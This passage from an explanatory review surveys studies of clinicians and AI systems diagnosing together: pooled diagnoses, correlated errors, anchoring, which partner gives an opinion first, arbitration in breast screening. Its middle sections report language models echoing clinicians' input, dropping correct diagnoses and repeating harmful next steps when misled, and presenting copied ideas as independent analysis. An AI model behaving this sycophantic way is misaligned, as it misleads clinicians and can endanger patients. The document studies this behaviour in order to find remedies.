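Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this with 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 responses from physicians, most of whom were still in training. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

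To pool the lists, they first matched different names for the same disease. They then gave the first diagnosis on each list one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight for the source's past accuracy and added them up for each diagnosis. Suppose one physician lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism, another lists heart failure and then pulmonary embolism, and a model lists pericarditis and then pulmonary embolism. With equal weights, pulmonary embolism scores 1.5 and each of the others scores 1, so the pooled list puts it first even though it was second on every list.

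Pooling one physician's diagnoses with one model's did better than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. Physicians omitted the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those cases.

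These percentages imply that the model with the fewest omissions and a typical physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been 17%, so the correlation between their misses (φ) is about 0.3. This correlation is about half the estimate for the mammograms, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Physicians and models seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, while pairs of models did so more often. When Zöller and colleagues pooled the opinions of five physicians, however, the models added less. The group omitted the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases, and the models supplied it in 17% to 32% of those.

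Gains in a clinic would probably be smaller, for several reasons. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over the common, straightforward ones that physicians mostly see, and Zöller and colleagues treat their improvement as an upper bound. The five models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models that miss fewer diagnoses would leave a physician less to correct. Most importantly, no physician saw a model's answer. The study shows that physicians' and models' opinions contain different information that a formula can use, but not that a physician who reads the model's list will use that information well.

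### When a second opinion adds little

Two AI systems may share many errors because they learned from similar material. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same answer when both were wrong, especially if they shared a developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models were also more correlated, so errors may not become more independent as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper gives overlapping training data as one of several possible explanations. Forecasting differs from diagnosis, but the result suggests that buying from different companies doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

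Medical results are more mixed. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* reports that four models shared very few mistakes. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models included the correct diagnosis among their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, while groups of three did so in 75.3%. Pooling AI systems can help even when they share some errors. Still, a hospital that wants one model to check another should first measure how often both fail on its own cases.

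A human and an AI can share a source of error. If a developer trains an image classifier to reproduce radiologists' past decisions, the classifier will tend to miss the same cancers they do. Training it on biopsy results and later diagnoses instead avoids much of this problem.

If information is missing from an image, both readers lack it, even if they learned to read images differently. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, two tests can be assumed independent only when they rest on different biology, and two readings of one mammogram do not. If the tumour isn't visible on the image, the woman needs a different examination rather than another reader. Similarly, a language model that works from a physician's notes can't take account of a symptom the physician left out.

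Fanshawe and colleagues describe patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If the misses were independent, a second test should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Instead, the second test missed the same cancer and added 48 false positives among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but that doesn't affect the count of extra false positives.

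Part of what a human reader adds seems to come from access to the patient's history. The AI that Kelly and colleagues tested, like the one in GEMINI, had no access to a woman's earlier mammograms, which human readers can usually consult. At first screens, where the humans had no earlier mammograms either, the AI would have recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader 11.8%, with similar numbers of cancers found. At later screens, the AI recalled more women than the humans did. An AI with the same history might therefore differ less from its human partner.

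A much weaker partner may add little, but when the gap in accuracy is modest, the partner's value also depends on how often both miss the same cases. Knowable Magazine reports an example from the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, in which an AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. Langlotz argues that the radiologists will still catch some of the 5% that the AI missed. If the misses were independent, the two together would find 99.5%. If the correlation between their misses (φ) were 0.5, they would find 96.2%, and the radiologists' contribution would fall from 4.5 percentage points to 1.2. At a φ of 0.69, the radiologists would miss every nodule the AI missed and add nothing.

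Whether a suggestion helps also depends on what the clinician already knows. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The models were about as accurate as physicians on these cases, but the specialists may already have thought of the diseases the models suggested. The less experienced physicians benefited much less when a model's answers were biased.

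### When a human has to combine the opinions

The results above mostly come from combining separate opinions with a formula or fixed rule. In a typical clinic, a human sees the AI's opinion and decides how much weight to give it. Nina Kottler, a radiology executive interviewed by Knowable Magazine, says the difficulty is getting the radiologist to accept the AI's result when it is right and dismiss it when it is wrong.

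*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews how well people managed this in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments covered many fields besides medicine, and a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. The review reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly in units of standard deviations.

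On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did better than both when the human was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Two of the experiments show this pattern. People scored 81% at identifying birds and the AI scored 73%, but people with the AI's help scored 90%. People scored 55% at detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI's help scored 69%, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

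The earlier trial with written cases, in which physicians using a language model scored well below the model alone, shows the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts or stuck to their first impressions.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) interpret the same experiments more hopefully in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session with no practice, so they had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable.

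When the AI explained its answers and participants received feedback, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues also note that gains are well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgments, as Zöller and colleagues did.

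This probably makes the older average too pessimistic as a forecast for clinicians who use the same AI for years. But experience helps only if the clinician finds out who was right. A radiologist who overrules the AI and clears a woman may wait up to three years to find out, and may never connect the result to that decision. A screening service could send each clinician the later outcomes of cases on which they and the AI disagreed.

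### Disagreement as a sign of a hard case

A disagreement helps a service decide which cases to review further, even when it doesn't show which reader is right. In the earlier example of 10,000 women and two independent readers, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the readers disagree about roughly 970 women. About 2.6% of them have cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the women and 0.04% of those whom both readers clear. A third reader's time is therefore much better used on the disagreements than on women chosen at random.

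Zöller and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for language models, in which a service consults another physician only if the first physician disagrees with a group of models or is unsure. This would preserve some of the benefit of a larger group without asking several physicians about every patient. The approach makes most sense if disagreements come from difficult cases rather than from one unusually careless reader. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* provides some support for this. It compared a model with radiologists on written reports of bone, joint and muscle scans, and found that differences in the diagnoses depended mainly on the case, not on the reader.

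Some cases are so hard that both readers get them wrong, and if they give the same wrong answer, their agreement can make a doubtful result look safe. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* tested two AI models on social media posts about mental health. Both were wrong on 3.8% of the posts, about four times the 0.9% expected if their errors were independent, and the paper attributes the excess to ambiguous text.

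Agreement between two readers is less reassuring when their misses are more correlated. If each reader misses 20% of cancers and their misses are independent, both are wrong in about 6% of the cancer cases on which they agree. At a correlation of φ = 0.5, this rises to 14%, although they disagree only half as often. A service that judged its AI by how rarely it disagreed with the radiologists would therefore favour the AI that least often warned them of a possible miss.

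A high rate of disagreement can also come from an outdated threshold for recall. When Kelly and colleagues connected their AI to two London services, without letting it affect anyone's care, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the threshold using images from several years earlier, and the equipment and the readers' habits had since changed. Many of the disagreements would have come from the threshold, not from difficult images. The team adjusted the threshold after about two weeks, but the AI's recall rate at the second service was still 10%, about twice that of the human readers.

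## Who gives an opinion first

A disagreement is useful as a warning only if the two readers formed their opinions separately. A reader who has seen the other's answer tends to shift towards it, an effect called anchoring. A physician who sees pulmonary embolism at the top of an AI's list may look hard for signs of a clot and give too little thought to an infection.

A physician's opinion can also influence a language model's. If a physician describes a case and adds that it looks like pneumonia, the model may list pneumonia even if it wouldn't have from the symptoms alone.

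Anchoring can improve a diagnosis by moving the clinician or the model towards a better opinion. It does harm when either moves just as readily towards a wrong one, or when someone treats an answer influenced by the first opinion as independent confirmation.

### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in training. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a physician but no extra medical training.

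In the AI-first group, physicians pasted a written case into the AI and saw its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, then compare the two sets of answers and comment on each diagnosis. The physicians could revise their answers after reading its response.

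The participants each completed up to six cases in an hour, for a total of 254. Physician graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

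Physicians scored higher with the AI whether it gave its opinion first or second. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues planned for enough cases to detect a ten-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

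AI alone scored an average of 87% in the paper's results, but the abstract gives 90%, probably by rounding up the median of 89.5% given in the discussion. The average is the fairer comparison with the physicians' scores. The AI's average comes from only 30 answers and did not differ significantly from the scores of physicians who used the AI.

The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would directly affect a patient. On these, the AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second physicians (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI-second physicians still improved on their own earlier answers by 14.9 points.

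In the AI-second group, scores for these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases but fell in 12 (8%). All but one of those 12 fell by a single point on a four-point scale. The AI-first group has no equivalent figure because its physicians had no earlier answers to compare, so the trial can't show how often seeing the AI first led a physician away from a correct answer.

The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second physicians' first answers, not from a separate control group. Those physicians then considered each case again, so some of their improvement might have occurred without the AI. The AI-first physicians answered only once, so their gain over the baseline is more convincing.

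Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. They randomised whole sessions instead of individual physicians, and the groups were unequal, with 27 physicians in the AI-first group and 43 in the AI-second group. The written cases already contained the patient's history and test results, so the physicians did not have to decide what to ask or which tests to order.

In the earlier trial, physicians who used a standard language model barely improved on the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the better results in their own trial to the system's collaborative design. Participants' experience with generative AI may also have helped, since only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

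### When the AI had seen the physician's answer

During the trial, the person running the sessions noticed that the AI's "independent" analysis often resembled what the physician had just entered. Everett and colleagues later checked this by comparing 58 of the AI's answers, 29 from each group, with the diagnoses that physicians in the AI-second group had given for the same cases.

The AI's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sample when the AI had already seen them, compared with 3% when it had seen only the case. Their next steps also matched completely more often when the AI had seen the physician's answers (52% compared with 24%). The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss as chance.

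The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's input, but such an instruction doesn't remove the physician's list from the text the AI is working from. To guarantee an independent analysis, the software has to withhold the list until the AI has answered.

Neither group in the trial compared two independent opinions, because the physician had seen the AI's answer in one group and the AI had seen the physician's in the other. This may partly explain why physicians in the AI-second group did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, since an AI that repeats a physician's ideas adds fewer new ones.

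Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people rate agreement more highly than correction, the model learns to agree.

### Expert and misleading input

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used simulations to study how a clinician's input affects an AI's recommendations. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Several models let users choose how much reasoning the model generates before answering, which gave 21 variants in total.

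Each variant answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

- The model received only the case.
- It also received an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and appropriate next steps.
- It also received a misleading version, with the correct diagnosis removed and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

The models again had instructions to do their own analysis and not mimic the clinician, but the share of answers containing at least three of the expert's diagnoses still rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers that real physicians had entered in the Everett trial. Among the physicians' better answers, this overlap rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

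In all 21 variants, expert input increased the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. But a model could achieve this just by copying the expert list, so the gain doesn't show that its reasoning improved.

Misleading input reduced the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 variants. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis but gave no reason to reject it. The affected models were dropping a diagnosis they would often have given on their own.

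Lopez and colleagues call this effect content steering and distinguish it from sycophancy. A physician can see when a model openly agrees with them, but has no easy way to tell when it includes their ideas in what it presents as its own analysis.

### Repeating harmful steps

The misleading input included 246 next steps that could harm a patient, for example by delaying necessary treatment or leading to an unnecessary invasive procedure. Clinicians rated the worst harm each step might cause. The table shows the average percentage of these steps that the models repeated.

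| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The middle column exaggerates the risk from any single answer, and both columns include steps that a model might have suggested without the misleading input. Lopez and colleagues therefore also compared each model's answers with the ones it gave when shown only the case. The share of the harmful steps in an average answer rose by 34 percentage points for GPT-4o but by no more than about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro.

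A physician who proposes a risky step and then sees it on the AI's list may feel reassured, even though the AI only repeated it. Lopez and colleagues did not test this reaction, because no physician read the models' answers.

### How models respond to argument

In the next experiment, a model first chose the most likely diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, or for a plausible but incorrect one if the model was right. An ideal model would always change a wrong answer and never change a correct one.

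| Model | Changed a wrong answer to the correct one | Changed a correct answer to the wrong one | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | Under 1 |
| Qwen3 80B, standard version | 93.5% | 74.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 41 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 20 |

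GPT-4o and LLaMA changed their answers in response to almost any argument, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 did so for very few. Both kinds of model were poor at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones, an ability the last column roughly measures. More reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but also to correct. The differences are approximate because the two kinds of argument necessarily involved different cases.

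GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time even when the clinician proposed one that an expert would not have considered. The effect of giving reasons depended on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning changed 45.7% of its correct answers when the clinician gave supporting reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only named a diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed fewer correct answers with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but defer to the clinician's authority when none are given, although they did not test this.

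These arguments were short and well written, so the results may not apply to a long, messy conversation. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

### Telling useful updating from echoing

A model should change its answer when a physician supplies new information or points out a mistake. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI described a patient as having a fever, and a participant objected that the case didn't mention one. The AI then withdrew the claim, citing the patient's temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), which supported the correction.

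When a model accepts a clinician's correction, that single exchange can't show whether it evaluated the correction, because a model that accepts every correction would have responded the same way. A hospital has to compare the model's answers without a clinician's input to its answers with correct input and with incorrect input. A model that moves only towards correct input is updating usefully, while one that moves equally towards both is echoing the clinician.

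Agreement is less reassuring when the AI echoes the physician, just as it is when the two share errors. In an invented example, a physician's leading diagnosis is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. An independent AI gives the same diagnosis in 70% of the cases where the physician is right and in 10% of those where the physician is wrong. The table compares this AI with one that switches to the physician's diagnosis in half of the cases where it would otherwise disagree, and with one that always copies the physician.

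| | Independent AI | AI that echoes half the time | AI that always echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI agrees with the physician | 520 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Share of those cases where the physician is right | 94% | 78% | 70% |
| Physician's 300 errors that the AI disputes | 270 | 135 | 0 |

The AI that repeats the physician's opinion half the time agrees with the physician more often than the independent AI does, but disputes only half as many of the physician's errors.

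### Remedies for a model that echoes

Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies that don't require retraining the model. In one, they added a statement before the clinician's list that the clinician was not confident in it. In another, they told the model that its user was inexperienced and prone to mistakes. They tried each alone and both together on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

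All three approaches made up for the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input, and none removed the benefit of expert input. Across the three models, the share of severely harmful steps repeated in more than half of the answers fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. For steps that could cause death, that share fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. With one of the approaches, the share of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated at least once rose from 40.7% to 51.9%.

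A physician who is confidently wrong is unlikely to add a statement of doubt. A hospital could have its software add one to every query, since the statement did not reduce the benefit of expert input. That would protect against some misleading input, but the query would still contain the physician's diagnosis.

Another remedy is to run the same query many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The only harmful steps left would be those in the right-hand column of the earlier table. This would also remove about a fifth of the helpful steps that an expert had suggested, and generating 20 answers takes far more computing than generating one.

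GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when given misleading input, but between 1.7 and 4.4 when it reasoned more. More reasoning had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before entering any human reasoning. This is probably the most dependable remedy for echoing, because the AI can't copy an opinion it hasn't received. The physician can still anchor on the AI's answer, unless they also give their own before seeing it.

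### Clinicians who commit before seeing the AI

An older experiment, reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of making clinicians record an opinion before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, while the other eight had to record their own findings first.

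The AI gave each finding a confidence score and displayed a red flag if the score reached 60%. Findings just above and just below this threshold should be about equally likely to be real, so a sharp difference in how often radiologists reported them suggests that the flag influenced the radiologists. Those who saw the AI's results immediately reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Among those who first committed to their own opinion, the figures were 40% and 25%. The flag therefore had less influence on radiologists who had already formed an opinion.

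Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's made radiologists slightly better at resisting its errors but slightly worse at using its correct answers. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who gave their opinion first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's opinion immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 90% and 91%, while the AI alone scored 94%.

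The radiologists who gave their answers first seem to have become attached to them. They changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments, which was about 5% of the ones where they had disagreed with the AI. They called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, although these rates varied greatly between individuals.

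Committing to an answer first did not take longer, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the experiment was small, and the radiologists knew that their answers would not affect any animal's treatment. For findings that needed urgent care, the radiologists anchored very little on the AI.

Other clinicians revise their opinions much more readily. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far participants in a pathology experiment moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete acceptance of the AI's estimate). The average was 0.51, and participants moved further under time pressure. The measure doesn't distinguish between movement towards good and bad advice.

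### Serial and concurrent work

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on 82 cases of rare hormonal and related disorders. The AI, PULSE, combined a language model with a search of the medical literature. In serial work, five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed it using PULSE's answer. In concurrent work, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answer from the start.

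The serial and concurrent groups were similarly accurate. The serial group's leading diagnosis was correct in 48% to 56% of cases, depending on the physician, and the concurrent group's in 45% to 62%. PULSE alone was correct in 57%. Without AI, junior specialists averaged 35% and residents 23%, so both ways of working appeared to help considerably.

Unlike in the veterinary experiment, the physicians who gave their own answer first (the serial group) ended up closer to the AI's answers than those in the concurrent group. The correlation between PULSE's results and the physicians' final ones was 0.72 to 0.88 in the serial group and 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent group. The serial group also corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer.

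One explanation is the difference in skill. The veterinary radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI, while the junior specialists were far less accurate than PULSE and had good reason to reconsider. PULSE also gave a diagnosis drawing on medical literature, which may be more persuasive than a red flag and a percentage. However, the two groups contained different people, and Huang and colleagues don't describe assigning them at random, so the contrast may reflect the individuals more than the order of work.

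How much a clinician follows an AI depends on more than who gives an opinion first. Asking clinicians to commit to an opinion first creates a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them, but it doesn't ensure they will weigh the AI's answer well.

### Keeping the opinions apart

A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to protect both from anchoring. The following procedure combines lessons from these studies, none of which tested it as a whole:

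1. The physician enters the patient's history, examination findings and test results in a new AI conversation, without naming a suspected diagnosis.
2. The software stores the AI's answer but doesn't show it yet.
3. The physician records the most likely diagnoses, the next steps and how confident they are.
4. The software shows both original answers side by side. If the AI also writes a comparison, the software labels it separately, because the AI has seen both opinions by then.
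5. The physician checks the differences against the patient's record and notes what evidence led to any change. If an important fact was missing, the physician adds it to the case and runs the AI again in a new conversation.

Ordinary software, rather than the AI, should control what appears and when. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to display a comparison of the two opinions but failed to do so in 10% of the cases where it gave its opinion second.

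Patients may also prefer a physician to form an assessment before receiving AI support. Participants in the experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* expressed this preference without being asked about it.

Physicians may take longer when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Among physicians who followed the instructions in the Everett trial, the AI-second group averaged 723 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference of about a minute and a half. Physicians may also dismiss good advice after committing to an answer, as the veterinary radiologists often seem to have done.

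A physician who withholds their suspicion from the AI can also deprive it of useful information. An experienced physician may recognise a pattern that is hard to express as a list of symptoms. The physician can discuss this pattern with the AI after comparing the two answers, but the AI's later responses are then no longer independent of the physician's opinion.

Even when the physician and the AI form their first opinions separately, the opinions are not fully independent. A physician who suspects pneumonia will ask about coughing and may forget to ask about a swollen leg. The AI then works from a record that reflects the suspicion, even if the word pneumonia never appears. A nurse or another physician could take a separate history, but that would require much more staff time.

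The procedure is hardest to follow in a busy emergency department, but *Stuck on Suggestions* found that the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. A hospital could require the procedure only for cases where a wrong diagnosis would be especially dangerous and there is time to compare the answers before treatment. For routine cases, the small and uncertain differences between the two orders may not justify the extra work.

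## What happens when clinician and AI disagree

In most hospitals, when a clinician and an AI disagree, the clinician chooses between the two opinions. If the question has only two answers, such as whether to recall a woman after screening, one of the opinions must be right. Either the clinician or the AI may be right, and the clinician may choose either opinion, so there are four possible outcomes.

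| | The clinician follows the AI | The clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | The AI's opinion corrects the clinician's error | The clinician's error stands |
| The AI is wrong | The clinician gives up a correct opinion | The clinician's correct opinion stands |

With many possible diagnoses, both opinions can also be wrong.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output when one's own examination would have revealed the error. Unwarranted rejection means dismissing a correct output that the available evidence supported. Each term covers only some of the cases in its box in the table. A radiologist who follows a wrong AI on an image that no expert could interpret has been unlucky rather than biased. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag because the tumour is still too small to see has made a reasonable decision with a bad result.

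Automation bias is harder to find in hospital records than rejection of the AI's advice. When a radiologist sees the AI's mark first and adopts it, the record shows agreement, even if the radiologist would have decided differently alone. Studies of recorded disagreements therefore provide better evidence about rejection than about automation bias.

### Why an override rate can't measure quality

Suppose two hospitals each record 100 disagreements. At each hospital, the AI turns out to be right in 40 of them, and the clinicians override it 60 times.

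| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the 60 cases where the AI was wrong | 50 | 30 |
| Overrides in the 40 cases where the AI was right | 10 | 30 |
| Override rate | 60% | 60% |
| Correct final decisions out of 100 | 80 | 40 |

The override rates are identical, but Hospital A makes twice as many correct decisions.

Clinicians can differ a great deal in how often they accept an AI's output. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with an AI that suggested text. Two of them accepted 68% and 66% of the suggestions, and the third accepted 41%. These rates don't show whether the third radiologist caught errors that the others let through or rejected good suggestions.

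How often clinicians should override the AI depends partly on its accuracy. They should reject most of its flags if most are false alarms, but few if the AI is very accurate. To judge how well its clinicians use the AI, a hospital has to find out which patients had the disease, then calculate how often clinicians rejected the AI's opinion when it was right and how often they accepted it when it was wrong.

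### Arbitration with an AI as the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how human arbitrators respond to an AI's opinions. They used the Google system that Kelly and colleagues had studied. The system's estimated gains in cancer detection applied only before arbitration.

The team started with past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. The AI could not process the images of 4,354 women (8.7%), for example because they had breast implants or more than the standard four images. Another 44 had incomplete or conflicting records, which left 45,602 for the analysis.

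Warren and colleagues put each woman's case through two versions of the screening process. The human arm used the opinions the first and second readers had recorded at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other also sent cases where both readers wanted a recall. The two arms together produced 8,732 arbitrations.

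Twenty-two accredited readers carried out these arbitrations in pairs. Each pair looked at the current and any earlier mammograms, then saw the previous opinions. In the AI arm, these were the first reader's notes and the AI's marks, which were boxes around suspicious areas, without scores. The readers had three to 36 years of experience, but only one had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and the true result.

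The pairs also arbitrated the cases from the human arm again. This made the comparison fairer, because readers may behave differently in a study, where their decisions don't affect patients.

| After arbitration | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |
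| Number of arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Sensitivity looks low because Warren and colleagues also counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the screen. Kelly and colleagues counted later diagnoses too.

The study tested whether the AI arm was non-inferior, meaning no more than five percentage points worse in sensitivity or specificity. The AI arm met both standards comfortably. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.2, and the interval for specificity ran from zero to a gain of 0.6. A five-point margin is very generous for specificity, since a fall of that size would mean almost 500 more false recalls for every 10,000 women, but it did not affect the conclusion because the interval excluded any fall.

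Replacing the second reader with AI cut human screening readings by 46%. This figure allows for the women whose images the AI couldn't process, who would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall. They rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, but by only 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall.

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, using the same five-to-one weighting for arbitrations as Kelly and colleagues. But applying that weighting to the numbers of readings and arbitrations Warren and colleagues report gives a saving of about 34%, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated.

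### Early cancers lost in arbitration

The AI's main promise in this study was earlier detection. It flagged many women whose original screening result was normal but who were later diagnosed with cancer. The next table shows the percentage of cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the percentage that still led to a recall afterwards.

| When the cancer was originally diagnosed | Number of cancers | Two humans: before → after | One human and the AI: before → after |
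|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screens (interval cancers) | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next routine screen | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 44 of the 136 interval cancers and the human arm 21. After arbitration, 12 remained flagged in the AI arm and eight in the human arm. Across all 723 cancers, the AI arm flagged 70 more than the human arm before arbitration (17% more) and nine more afterwards (less than 3% more). Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with the AI did not lead to earlier detection once arbitration was included.

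The pairs dismissed most of the interval cancers flagged in each arm, about 73% in the AI arm and 62% in the human arm. Cancers of this kind are hard to recognise whether an AI or a human flags them.

Arbitration raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%, so fewer healthy women were wrongly flagged. Of the 8,732 cases the pairs arbitrated, only 584, or about one in 15, involved a woman with cancer.

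### The 93 overruled cancers

In 93 cases, the AI flagged a woman who had cancer or later developed it, and the arbitrators decided not to recall her. The original service had found 13 of these cancers at the same screen. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next routine screen.

It would be wrong to count all 93 as unwarranted rejections. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of the cases, which allowed Warren and colleagues to check where the AI had placed its boxes:

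- In 36 cases, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but also at least one other area.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In the remaining four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had marked only one correctly.

In the first group, the arbitrators had good reason to dismiss the flag, and if they had recalled the woman anyway, the clinic might have investigated the wrong spot and cleared her. Even when the box was correctly placed, further tests might not have found a cancer that appeared up to three years later. The experts also had hindsight, because they could use the later diagnostic images to work out where to look on the earlier ones.

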